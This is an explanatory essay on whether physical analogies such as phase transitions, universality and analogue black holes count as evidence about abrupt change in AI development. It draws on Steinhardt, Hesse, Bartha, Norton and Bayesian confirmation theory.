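# When physical analogies such as phase transitions count as evidence about AI development

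## What does it mean to compare AI development to a physical system?

A physical analogy for artificial intelligence (AI) compares AI systems, or the research that produces them, to a system from the natural sciences, such as freezing water, a nuclear reactor or an evolving species. Such comparisons are common. Researchers write of abilities that "emerge" as models grow, and of a field nearing "critical mass". Often these are only figures of speech. But sometimes the writer offers the physics as a reason to expect something of AI, such as abrupt change, and then it matters whether the reason is a good one.

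In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt made an unusually explicit argument of this sort. (ML is machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.) He started from the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972) and from everyday examples of how more of something can bring a change in kind. A bit of uranium does nothing special, but a large amount packed densely enough sustains a nuclear reaction. A single water molecule is not wet. Ten thousand cars might cross a stretch of highway in 15 minutes, while twenty thousand might need over an hour. Steinhardt then gave four cases from the history of machine learning in which more data, computation or training had brought a change in kind. The page that introduces his series, *More Is Different for AI*, argues that machine learning has changed qualitatively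 as it grew, that such changes are commonplace in physics, biology and economics, and that "consequently" more of them should follow.

Anderson himself was arguing against the belief that whoever knows the fundamental laws can work out everything else from them. One of his examples is a series of molecules that obey the same laws but behave differently. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip, and the nitrogen passes through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, inverting at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms keeps its handedness permanently. Anderson also points out that physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before anyone did.

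This supports the view that knowing the parts may not be enough to understand the whole. It does not show how often growth brings surprises, which a forecaster would want to know. Anderson was also wary of applying the physics to distant fields. He wrote that "there may well be no useful parallel" between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and in cultural and biological ones, beyond the general point that wholes are hard to build up from parts.

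### What an analogy can be for

Some analogies are useful because they suggest a hypothesis. Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, noticed that training a neural network resembles the procedure that generates many fractals, the shapes that show new detail at every magnification. In both, someone applies a function repeatedly to its own output, and the result either stays bounded or grows without limit, depending on a few settings. So he mapped which settings let training succeed and which made it fail, and found that the boundary between them was a fractal. The map is the evidence for this finding, which no longer depends on the resemblance that suggested it.

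Other analogies are meant to explain. A lecturer may compare training to a ball rolling down a hilly landscape, and the comparison works if it helps students understand the procedure. It gives them no reason to think that training will reach the lowest point in the landscape.

An analogy can also support a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support a further similarity. The argument reasons from one system, called the source, to the other, called the target. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives a simple example: AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, and governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI. Such arguments vary greatly in strength. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by running water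 through pipes, because the same equations govern both. In 1785, Thomas Reid listed what the other planets share with Earth (they orbit the sun, they turn on an axis, several have moons) and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited.

Only this last use is evidence. It is easy to confuse the others with it, because an idea suggested by an analogy can still seem supported by that analogy long after it should have been tested. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, and spent years searching the spectra for the matching patterns. Quantum theory later explained the spectra in an entirely different way.

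Steinhardt explicitly treats other sciences as evidence about AI. In a companion piece, *Appendix: More Is Different in Other Domains*, he calls extrapolation from his four AI cases "pretty sketchy" and turns to other sciences for a prior, a degree of belief to hold before looking at the AI cases. He reports that forming this prior changed his views about as much as the four cases combined. He gives the most weight to biology. In both biology and AI, an optimization process (evolution or training) assembles simple, well-understood parts into wholes that are hard to understand, though he thinks comparisons between artificial and biological neurons are overdone.

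That is a real similarity, and it makes the argument better than a list of curiosities. The argument is weaker on how common qualitative change is, because Steinhardt mostly collects examples of it. Many properties simply add up, so that twice as much water has twice the mass. Mass, volume and charge are the standard examples, as McKenzie (2025) notes in *Emergence*.

### Water and a magnet

Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any qualitative change caused by an increase in scale, and "phase transition" for a sharp one. The term "phase transition" has a narrower meaning in physics.

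Water in an open pot boils at 100 °C, turning to steam that is about 1,600 times less dense. Temperature here is a control parameter, a quantity that the experimenter varies. Density is the order parameter, the measured quantity that distinguishes the two phases. Boiling is a first-order transition, which means that the order parameter jumps and both phases can exist side by side, as the bubbles in the pot show. The jump gets smaller as the pressure rises and disappears at water's critical point, at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. A transition in which the order parameter changes without a jump, as it does there, is called continuous.

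Beyond the critical point, there is no boundary between liquid and vapor. An experimenter can therefore turn liquid water into vapor without crossing a transition, by raising the pressure, heating the water and then lowering the pressure. McKenzie uses this example to show that novelty and abruptness are separate properties, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Boiling is abrupt even though liquid and gas differ only in degree, while some materials, such as glasses, pass smoothly into a state that is new in kind.

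A magnet makes the mathematics easier to see. The standard simplified version is the Ising model, a grid of "spins" that each point up (+1) or down (−1), with neighbors that have lower energy when they agree. The order parameter is the magnetization $m$, the average of all the spins. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, derives its behavior with a shortcut, mean field theory, which replaces the fluctuating neighbors of each spin with their average:

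$$m = \tanh\left(h + \frac{T_c}{T}\,m\right)$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, $T_c$ the critical temperature and $h$ the strength of an outside magnetic field. With no field and $T$ above $T_c$, the only solution is $m = 0$, so as many spins point up as down. Below $T_c$ two further solutions appear, one up and one down, and the magnet settles into one of them. Close to $T_c$, both have magnitude $\sqrt{3(T_c - T)/T}$. At one percent below $T_c$ the magnetization is already about 17 percent of its maximum, although it grew from zero without a jump. At $T_c$, patches of aligned spins occur at every size, from a few neighbors to the whole grid.

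The square root in that formula is wrong for real materials. Johannes van der Waals, who worked out a similar theory for fluids in 1873, knew that the measured density difference near the critical point follows a power close to one third, not one half. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists a modern measurement of 0.324 for a simple fluid. Fluid mixtures and certain magnets have critical powers that substantially agree with those of simple fluids, even though a fluid has no grid and no spins. Physicists call this agreement universality, meaning that systems with different small-scale details can behave identically at large scale near a critical point. The review *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* lists the liquid–vapor transition and magnets with a single preferred axis in the same class.

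Universality is the best reason to think that studying a magnet can teach us about something that is not a magnet, but it has conditions. According to Kadanoff, a system's universality class depends mainly on the symmetry of its order parameter and the number of dimensions of space. A system can be large and have many interacting parts without having a phase transition. If a magnet's spins are arranged in a single line instead of a grid, for example, there is no transition at any temperature above absolute zero, because one break in the chain cuts off everything beyond it.

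There is a further oddity, which matters for anyone who wants to find phase transitions in a computer. Strictly speaking, no finite system has one. Statistical mechanics derives the properties of a magnet from a sum over all its possible arrangements $c$, each with energy $H(c)$:

$$Z = \sum_c e^{-H(c)/T}$$

With finitely many spins, this sum has finitely many terms, each smooth and positive. Its logarithm is therefore smooth, and so is the magnetization derived from it, which means the magnetization can jump only if the sum is infinite. Kadanoff (2010) calls this the "extended singularity theorem" in *Theories of Matter*. It was not yet obvious in 1937, when the audience at a meeting could not agree on whether the sum could account for a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

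A toy calculation shows why transitions in real magnets look sharp even though the magnets are finite. Suppose that $N$ spins are coupled so strongly that they can only point all up or all down. Their average in a field $h$ is then $m = \tanh(Nh)$. In a weak field of $h = 0.01$, one spin gives an average of 0.01, a hundred give 0.76, and ten thousand give 1 to many decimal places. The slope at $h = 0$ is $N$, so the curve approaches a jump as $N$ grows. A glass of water holds nearly $10^{25}$ molecules, so the rounding of its transitions is far too small to measure. In a smaller system, the sign of a transition is a curve that keeps getting steeper as the system grows, since a curve that is steep at one size may not reflect a transition.

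### Training a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights (or parameters). In a language model the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single word it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so a probability of one quarter costs 1.39 and a probability of one half costs 0.69. Training reduces the average loss by gradient descent. A program computes in which direction a small change of the weights $w$ would raise the loss $L$ fastest, and moves them a short step the other way:

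$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The program repeats the step thousands or millions of times on different pieces of data. The weights begin at random values that depend on a number called the seed. Two runs with different seeds produce different models of the same size, and one may learn a skill later than the other, or never learn it.

Researchers test a finished model's abilities with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They use "scale" to mean the size of the model, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training.

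The word "scale" is ambiguous in a way that complicates the comparison with physics. McKenzie remarks that the "size of the system" for a language model could mean its run time, its training data or its number of parameters. In a magnet, changing the temperature takes the system through the transition, while adding spins makes the transition sharper. Steinhardt's examples of cars and uranium involve adding parts, whereas boiling water involves heating a system that was already enormous. People who say that AI undergoes a phase transition "with scale" usually don't specify whether scale corresponds to the number of parts or to a variable like temperature.

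### One network, many models, a whole field

Steinhardt's four AI cases also involve more than one kind of object. One case, which researchers call grokking, concerns a single network whose weights pass from one condition to another during training. On certain small mathematical datasets, networks answer every training example correctly after 1,000 steps but almost no unseen ones. Their score on unseen examples starts to climb around step 100,000 and is nearly perfect by a million steps.

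The next case compares finished models of different sizes. In GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020, scores on a standard translation measure rose from about 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters. Researchers drew that curve by connecting the scores of separately trained networks, so no single network underwent the change. Most discussion of "emergent abilities" in language models is about curves like this.

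The remaining two cases are about AI research as a whole. Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, and IBM published its first such model in 1988. By then the price of a gigabyte of storage had been falling for years, from over \$100,000 in 1981 to \$9,000 in 1990. Faster hardware later made very deep networks practical. In both cases, prices, ideas and funding all helped change what people found worth trying.

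Evidence for a claim about one of these objects does not by itself support the same claim about another. A model might acquire ten thousand small skills, each suddenly, and still improve smoothly overall because it acquires them at different times. Conversely, if a company trains steadily better models but releases one only every two years, its customers see sudden jumps even though no network improved suddenly.

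Steinhardt's own extrapolation has this problem. He dates his four transitions to around 1995, around 2015, 2020 and 2021, and infers that trends will break more and more often. But in 2021 researchers described grokking, which happens inside small networks whenever someone trains them in a certain way, while 1995 is roughly when a research community changed its methods. These events are too different in kind for their dates to establish a rate. He concedes in a note that selection and recency probably bias the list, but he expects a more careful list to support the same point, and he offers to bet on further transitions.

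Even a basic description of progress across the field depends on the choice of measure. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, first presents an index of models' scores on more than 40 benchmarks. He supposes that his audience will see "a bunch of lines going up", while he feels vertigo because he knows a little of what lies behind the lines. He then describes the same years as a list of achievements: a pass on the bar exam in March 2023, a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, gold in July 2025, and after that new proofs and the discovery of previously unknown software flaws. Described this way, progress comes in steps. At least some of these steps result from the measure, since the system that won silver in 2024 scored 28 points and the threshold for gold was 29.

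## What separates a good argument by analogy from a bad one?

In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, physicists often thought of heat as a fluid. Heat passes from hot bodies to cold ones much as water runs from high pressure to low, and this comparison led physicists to a correct description of how heat spreads through a solid. It also led them to conclude that heat is conserved, meaning that its total amount never changes, since a fluid that leaves one place has to turn up in another. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had disproved this by showing that heat can turn into mechanical work and work into heat. The philosopher of science John Norton uses the case as a warning in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), because both conclusions looked well supported at the time.

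Both also have the same form: known similarities between source and target, a further feature of the source, and the conclusion that the target has that feature too, or a counterpart of it. In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments as a table, with one column for each system. For heat, the table might look like this:

| Water in a pipe (source) | Heat in a metal bar (target) |
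|---|---|
| Flows from high pressure to low | Flows from high temperature to low |
| Flows faster if the pressure difference is larger | Flows faster if the temperature difference is larger |
| Total amount never changes | Total amount never changes (inferred) |

In Hesse's terms, horizontal relations run across a row and are the similarities and differences between the two systems. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the features of a single system, as when a pressure difference causes water to flow. Much of the philosophical debate since Hesse has been about how much weight each kind deserves.

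### Why counting similarities fails

Counting similarities can't establish how strong an analogy is, because there is no way of counting the properties two things share. John Stuart Mill's view requires such a count. He thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a probability of 0.9 that they agree in the next one. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* (Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn, 2021) repeats an argument against such counts by the philosopher W. V. Quine: if belonging to any set of objects counts as a property, then every pair of objects has the same number of properties in common. Among ten objects, for example, any two belong together to $2^8 = 256$ sets. By that count an apple is as similar to a tennis ball as it is to a pear. Someone could count only the properties that matter, but then judging the analogy depends on deciding which ones matter.

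Even an exact similarity can fail to support a conclusion. Peter Achinstein, in *Models, Analogies, and Theories* (1964), compared swans with line segments, matching "has the same color as" for swans to "has the same length as" for segments. Both relations obey the same logical rules. Each swan or segment matches itself, if one matches another then the second matches the first, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that segments of the same length do so too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans gather.

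A single difference can outweigh everything two systems share. A line of magnetic spins, for example, differs from a grid of them only in its arrangement, but that difference is enough to remove the phase transition.

### What connects the features

Hesse therefore set three conditions for an acceptable argument by analogy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. First, the two systems must share observable properties, which she called a material analogy. (Later writers use the term more broadly, for any shared properties or causes that go beyond mathematical form.) Second, the shared features must be causally related to the feature that the argument transfers to the target. Third, the target must not have been shown to lack the essential properties or causes of the source.

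The swans fail the causal condition. The fluid theory of heat met all three conditions until Joule showed that heat isn't conserved. Hesse says the analogy then became unacceptable, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow. That goes too far, since the theory of how heat spreads through a solid survived. Hesse judged the analogy as a whole, but which properties are essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it.

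Her causal condition is also too strict, because it would rule out a good argument that Benjamin Franklin made in 1749. He listed twelve features that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its color, crooked path and sulfurous smell. Metal points attract the electrical fluid, so he suggested that they would attract lightning too, and he asked for an experiment to test this. He knew of no causal link between the twelve features and being attracted by metal points.

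In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that an analogy depends on relations between things rather than on the things' own attributes. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. The fact that both tend to be cylindrical is irrelevant. In her theory, people interpreting an analogy also favor relations that belong to a connected system, which she called the systematicity principle. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than a planet, because mass is connected to the force and the orbit, but they ignore the fact that the sun is hotter.

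One of Gentner's examples is "Heat is like water", used to explain why a warm house cools down in winter. The listener may know that a vessel of water can have a lid and that water runs out of a punctured vessel. Only the second fact carries over, because it connects a cause with an effect. This rule describes well how people understand the comparison, but it would have failed as a test of the comparison's conclusions. The conservation of fluid is at least as well connected to the rest of the theory that heat is a fluid as the leak is, yet heat is not conserved.

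An example from planetary science shows more clearly that systematicity doesn't measure the strength of an argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and in 1993 McKay suggested by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today matches Antarctica more systematically than Mars 3.5 billion years ago does, because both are freezing, while ancient Mars was probably warmer. But cold hinders life, so the lakes are better evidence for past life on Mars than for life there now.

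Gentner can fairly answer that she was explaining how people interpret analogies. In a footnote to the 1983 paper she called the plausibility of the resulting inferences "a separate matter", and Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, lists consistency with what is already known about the target as a further check. She also reports that people are poor at finding structural matches, so the ease with which a comparison comes to mind is weak evidence that it is a good one. In one experiment, participants had to make a persuasive case by analogy and could draw on popular films they had seen. When the situation resembled a film on the surface, 70 percent used the film, compared with 30 percent when it shared only the underlying structure.

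Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, starts from the vertical relations instead. His articulation model, which he summarizes in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), has two requirements. Prior association requires a clearly stated connection in the source between the shared features and the feature to be transferred. Potential for generalization requires that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

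A small piece of geometry shows how this works. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. To see why, call the sides $x$ and $y$. The perimeter fixes their sum, $x + y = c$, so the area is

$$xy = x(c - x),$$

and calculus puts the maximum at $x = c/2$. Someone might now guess that of all boxes with a given total length of edges, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha tells us to go through the proof and list what it uses, which he calls the critical factors. It uses a formula for the area, a fixed sum of sides and a test for finding a maximum. Boxes have counterparts of all of these. The guess is therefore worth pursuing, and it turns out to be true. That boxes have an extra dimension would count against it only if this took away something the proof needs. Bartha's term for a known difference of that kind is a critical disanalogy.

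Applied to heat, the model separates two arguments that Hesse ran together. One is about flow. In a pipe, a pressure difference drives the water, and whatever leaves one section enters the next. A metal bar has a temperature difference, and as long as the heat does no work, none of it goes missing on the way. These two facts are enough to derive the equation for the temperature $T$ at position $x$ and time $t$,

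$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = D\,\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2},$$

where $D$ depends on the material. (A point warms up when more heat flows in from one side than flows out the other.) The other argument is about conservation in general. Water keeps its total amount because it is a substance, so the critical factor is that heat is a substance too. Around 1800 nobody had shown that it wasn't, and the argument deserved to be taken seriously. Joule's work produced a critical disanalogy for this second argument and left the first one standing.

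This seems to me the most useful of the accounts, but it sets a low bar.

An argument passes Bartha's test if at least one critical factor is known to have a counterpart in the target and none is known to lack one. The second condition is easier to meet when less is known about the target, so an argument about a large neural network could pass simply because nobody has looked for a disanalogy. Bartha therefore claims only that the conclusion of an argument that passes is worth investigating.

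Norton's deeper objection is that to check the connection in the source, a critic needs to know what makes a causal argument, an explanation or a statistical inference good. A complete set of rules for analogy would therefore have to include rules for all of these. Walliser and colleagues similarly complain that "critical" is ambiguous. Bartha replies that he never meant to provide a logic. His model is a guide to what an advocate presenting an analogy and a polite but skeptical critic should argue about.

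### Facts in place of rules

Norton thinks the search for general rules is a mistake. In his view, an inference from one system to another is always justified by a particular fact that covers both, which he calls the fact of analogy, so anyone who doubts the inference should investigate that fact.

Norton's clearest example is Galileo, who in 1610 used his telescope to watch sunlight advance across the moon. Points of light appeared ahead of the bright edge, grew, and merged with it, just as the sun lights mountaintops on Earth before it reaches the plains. Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains. The fact of analogy here is that straight rays of sunlight make the shadows in both places. Given that fact, the argument needs only geometry, which Galileo also used to calculate that the highest peaks rise about four miles. The Earth hardly matters to the argument, since, as Norton points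 out, Galileo could as well have mentioned a person's nose, which lights up first when they turn their head toward a lantern.

For heat, the corresponding fact would be a measured law of how fast heat flows across a given temperature difference. Such a law supports conclusions about metal bars but not about steam engines, where heat does work. Norton doubts that better logic would have prevented the mistake; physicists had to learn more about heat. He notes that a causal condition like Hesse's would not have helped, since the flow of heat would indeed be causally connected with its being a substance.

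Bartha agrees that this is the right account of Galileo, but he objects that researchers often don't have the shared fact yet because they are still trying to discover it. Physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks, including George Stokes and George Stoney, expected the frequencies of hydrogen's spectral lines to form whole-number ratios. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, so their inference had no warrant on Norton's account, yet it was reasonable for them to look for those ratios. Likewise, people who compare AI to a physical system often have a resemblance but no established law that covers both sides.

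### When only the mathematics matches

In a formal analogy, the same equation describes both systems, whatever they are made of. For example, the voltage across a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow times a constant. If physicists have already established the equation for both systems, one can be used to calculate the behavior of the other, as the engineers did with water pipes. The analogy is harder to judge when nobody yet knows whether the mathematics applies to the target system.

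Hesse thought that a purely formal analogy was useless for prediction. The same equation describes an elliptical membrane and an acrobat keeping their balance, but nothing in one resembles its counterpart in the other. Walliser and colleagues give the example of traffic between two towns, which grows with their populations and shrinks with the distance between them, much like gravity between two masses. That similarity is no reason to look for an equivalent of orbits in traffic.

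The philosopher Mark Steiner pointed out that physicists have nonetheless had great success with purely mathematical analogies. Erwin Schrödinger, for instance, guessed the form of a relativistic wave equation through what Steiner considered purely mathematical substitutions. Steiner called these analogies "Pythagorean" and thought their success should puzzle us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha responds by breaking each of Steiner's examples into steps and showing that at least one step had a physical basis.

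Joseph Priestley's argument about electricity fits Bartha's view well. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so there is no gravitational force inside a hollow shell of uniform density. Priestley knew that there was no electrical influence inside a charged shell, and in 1769 he suggested that electricity obeys the same law. Much of the argument's strength comes from the mathematics. But gravity and electricity are also both forces, and people at the time thought that both acted at a distance, so there was some prospect of a single physical theory for the two.

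Doreen Fraser, in *Justifying the use of purely formal analogies in physics* (2022), argues that another case cannot be explained this way. In 1974 Kenneth Wilson and John Kogut applied renormalization group methods, which Wilson had developed for magnets near the critical point, to particle physics. In these methods, a physicist repeatedly rescales the description of a system and follows how it changes from small distances to large ones. Physicists in both fields faced infinitely many variables, and quantities they wanted to calculate came out infinite.

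To carry this over, Wilson and Kogut matched the spins of the Ising model with the values of a quantum field on a grid. They matched the correlation between two distant spins with a quantity that gives, roughly, the probability that a particle travels from one place to another. The formulas agree only if one replaces the time $t$ with $-it$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. Space in the magnet therefore corresponds to space and time together in the particle theory. The method worked even though cause and effect in the magnet do not correspond to cause and effect among the particles.

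I find no good reason to resist

 Fraser's example, but it establishes less than it might seem to. What crossed over was a procedure for building models, and its test was whether it produced finite answers. Fraser says that the analogy made the resulting model worth taking seriously and gave no reason to think that any particular system behaves as the model does. She explicitly denies that a purely formal analogy can support conclusions about physical, biological or economic facts. By the same standard, a researcher may borrow the mathematics of magnets to study neural networks, and may learn a lot by doing so, but the borrowing is not evidence that a network has a phase transition. (Universality would be a further argument, with its own conditions.)

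### Four questions

Despite their disagreements, these philosophers would have a critic ask much the same things about a proposed analogy:

1. What produces the feature in the source?
2. Is that also present in the target?
3. Does any known difference between the two remove it?
4. What does the comparison predict that a rival explanation does not?

Someone who argues that AI will change abruptly because water boils abruptly needs to explain what makes boiling abrupt, which involves the attraction among enormous numbers of molecules, and then identify what plays the same role in AI. Having many small components in common isn't enough, since a one-dimensional line of spins with short-range interactions also has many components but no phase transition above absolute zero.

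The last question is the easiest to forget. The rival to the fluid theory was that heat is motion among the particles of a body. Heat flows from hot to cold on either theory, so measuring that flow could not have decided between them, but experiments with friction could. If heat is a fluid, rubbing a piece of metal can only release the heat it already contains, whereas if heat is motion, rubbing will produce more for as long as it continues. Similarly, AI's step from silver to gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad is weak evidence of a sudden transition, because steady improvement would have produced it too.

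Norton would resist using even this short list as a test that an analogy can pass. The first question seems to need a general account of causation, and he doubts that there is one. He thinks scientists settle such matters by measurement. In the 1930s physicists compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. The textbook writers John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed what the two have in common, such as a volume proportional to the number of particles, and how they differ. The particles in a nucleus obey quantum mechanics, while the molecules in a drop move classically. Blatt and Weisskopf suspected that the analogy was "only very superficial", but they worked out what the model implied and compared it with experiments instead of weighing the similarities against the differences.

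The model predicted energy levels that were too far apart. It did much better on fission, the splitting of a nucleus. It implies that a nucleus becomes unstable when the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, reaches about 42. For the common form of uranium the figure is $92^2/238 \approx 35.6$, close enough to the limit to explain why uranium splits so readily. On Norton's view, Blatt and Weisskopf could not have used any list of questions to work out in advance which prediction to trust.

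## Can an observation in one system confirm a claim about another?

Physicists could test the liquid-drop model on real nuclei, but nobody can test an AI system that does not exist yet, and some physical systems are also inaccessible. In these cases, researchers can experiment only on the source of the analogy, and it is unclear whether their results are evidence about the target. Philosophers of physics have argued about this since 2017, mostly over black holes and in terms of Bayesian probability. Bayesian probability represents how strongly someone believes a claim as a number between 0 and 1, and gives a fixed rule for how evidence should change that number.

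### The problem of old evidence

Let $P(H)$ be someone's initial belief in a hypothesis $H$ (the prior) and $P(H \mid E)$ their belief after learning $E$. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

$$P(H \mid E) = P(H)\,\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

Evidence $E$ confirms a hypothesis $H$, in the Bayesian sense, if learning $E$ raises belief in $H$. That happens when $E$ is more probable if $H$ is true than it is overall. If someone already knew $E$, then $P(E)$ and $P(E \mid H)$ are both 1 for them, so $E$ does not change their belief in $H$.

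This is awkward for arguments by analogy, because they usually start from similarities that everyone accepts. Reid knew that the planets orbit the sun long before he used the fact to argue that they might have inhabitants. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann et al., 2019) reports Bartha's conclusion that an analogy can justify giving a hypothesis a prior worth taking seriously but cannot confirm it. Steinhardt used other sciences to form a prior in this way. Forming a prior from boiling water and nuclear reactors and then citing them again as support for the same forecast would be double counting.

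An experiment on the source avoids the problem, since its result is new. But a new result about the source may still not bear on the target. In 2005 a team in Paris found that an oil droplet bouncing on a vibrating liquid can travel across the surface, pushed by the waves it makes. Such droplets imitate some behavior of quantum particles, including orbits of only certain sizes. Several researchers have compared them to a 1920s theory by Louis de Broglie in which a wave guides each particle. In *What can bouncing oil droplets tell us about quantum mechanics?* (2020), Evans and Thébault argue that the droplets illustrate this theory without confirming it. The wave on the liquid is visible, but it corresponds to something in de Broglie's theory that nobody can observe. The experiments show how a guiding wave could produce quantum behavior, but they don't show that such a wave guides quantum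 particles.

### Dumb holes

Black holes offer a better case. In 1975 Stephen Hawking published a calculation that black holes give off faint thermal radiation. The radiation is too weak for astronomers to pick out from the background radiation that fills the universe. The calculation is also open to doubt, because gravity stretches any light that escapes from near a black hole. Radiation that arrives far away at an ordinary wavelength must have started with a wavelength far below $10^{-35}$ meters, where physicists expect the theories Hawking used to break down. *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (Gryb, Palacios and Thébault, 2018) quotes an estimate by the physicist William Unruh of the energies involved. To explain the radiation from a black hole as heavy as the sun one second after it forms, the calculation needs frequencies whose energy is $e^{100{,}000}$ times that of the whole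 universe.

In 1981 Unruh proposed studying sound instead of light. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2019) describes a simple version, in which water drains from a bathtub while a loudspeaker below the drain sends sound up through it. If the water runs down faster than sound travels, no sound can get out, just as no light can get out of a black hole. Unruh called this a dumb hole, meaning mute. He showed that its sound waves obey the same equation as a simplified form of light around a black hole, so Hawking's derivation also predicts faint thermal sound from a dumb hole.

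The derivation has the same flaw. When the sound is traced back to its origin, its wavelength is shorter than the distance between molecules, and the equations for a fluid no longer apply at that scale. If the experiment shows that a real fluid gives off the predicted sound even though it consists of molecules, then the flaw did not invalidate the prediction in that case, and perhaps it does not for black holes either.

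Experimenters reported signs of the Hawking effect in water waves in 2011. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported it in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum system. He inferred the radiation from correlations between the two sides of the horizon rather than measuring it directly. Steinhauer has spoken of "experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction", while the physicist Daniel Harlow said that such experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes".

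### Why small-scale details can stop mattering

Siding with Steinhauer requires a reason to think that the difference between molecules and whatever space consists of does not matter. An argument that a phenomenon will appear regardless of the underlying details is called a universality argument. Physicists have an excellent one for magnets and fluids near a critical point, based on Wilson's renormalization methods.

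The line of spins, which has no phase transition, is the easiest place to see how renormalization works. Let $t$ measure how strongly neighboring spins agree, from 0 (they are independent) to 1 (they always match). A physicist can average over every second spin. The remaining spins form another line of the same kind, but with a weaker coupling:

$$t' = t^2$$

Starting from $t = 0.9$, repeated rounds give 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19, 0.03 and 0.001. Any other starting value below 1 also shrinks toward zero. All such lines look alike from far enough away, and none is magnetized.

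On a grid, each round also creates new kinds of coupling, but a particular set of couplings, called a fixed point, stays the same under further rounds. Near the critical temperature, most differences between materials shrink with every round, while any departure from the critical temperature grows. Different materials therefore approach the same fixed point, which determines the critical powers that experimenters measure.

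Gryb and colleagues distinguish robustness from universality. A phenomenon is robust if it survives changes in the microscopic details of one type of system, such as impurities in a magnet. It is universal if it occurs in different types of system, such as magnets and fluids. Renormalization explains both in the same way and applies to realistic materials, and measurements support it. The arguments about Hawking radiation are weaker. Gryb and colleagues examined three families of them and found that those covering a wide range of microscopic physics covered different types of black hole poorly, and vice versa.

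Dardashti and colleagues rely mainly on an argument that Unruh and Ralf Schützhold published in 2005. It shows that many possible changes to physics at very short wavelengths would hardly affect the radiation if certain conditions hold. For example, the shortest waves must start in their lowest energy state. Nobody knows whether real black holes meet these conditions.

### The theorem

Dardashti and colleagues work out what an experiment would show if such an argument were at least plausible. They use four claims:

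- $M$: Hawking's model describes black holes accurately.
- $A$: the matching model describes the laboratory system accurately.
- $E$: experimenters observe the predicted radiation in the laboratory.
- $X$: physics at extremely short wavelengths does not significantly affect Hawking radiation, in any of these systems.

In their network of probabilities, $X$ bears on both $M$ and $A$, and $A$ bears on $E$. There are no other links, so the experiment can affect belief in $M$ only by way of $X$. They prove that $P(M \mid E) > P(M)$ if

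$$0 < P(X) < 1, \quad P(M \mid X) > P(M \mid \neg X),$$
$$P(A \mid X) > P(A \mid \neg X), \quad P(E \mid A) > P(E \mid \neg A),$$

where $\neg$ means "not". The shared equation does not appear anywhere in these conditions. Dardashti and colleagues hold that, for someone who sees no common assumption behind the two models, the match in the mathematics gives no reason to change their belief about black holes. This fits Fraser's view of purely formal analogies.

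Some invented numbers show how much belief might move. Suppose that $P(X)$ is 0.5, that $M$ has probability 0.8 if $X$ is true and 0.4 if not, and that $A$ has probability 0.9 if $X$ is true and 0.5 if not. The experimenters see the radiation with probability 0.9 if $A$ is true and 0.1 if it is false. Before the experiment, belief in $M$ is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.60$. The probability of seeing the radiation is

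$$P(E \mid X) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$
$$P(E \mid \neg X) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.50$$

A successful experiment raises belief in $X$ from 0.5 to $0.41/0.66 \approx 0.62$. This raises belief in $M$ by about five percentage points, to $0.62 \times 0.8 + 0.38 \times 0.4 \approx 0.65$.

In general, the gain is

$$\frac{P(X)\,P(\neg X)}{P(E)}\,\big[P(M \mid X) - P(M \mid \neg X)\big]\big[P(A \mid X) - P(A \mid \neg X)\big]\big[P(E \mid A) - P(E \mid \neg A)\big]$$

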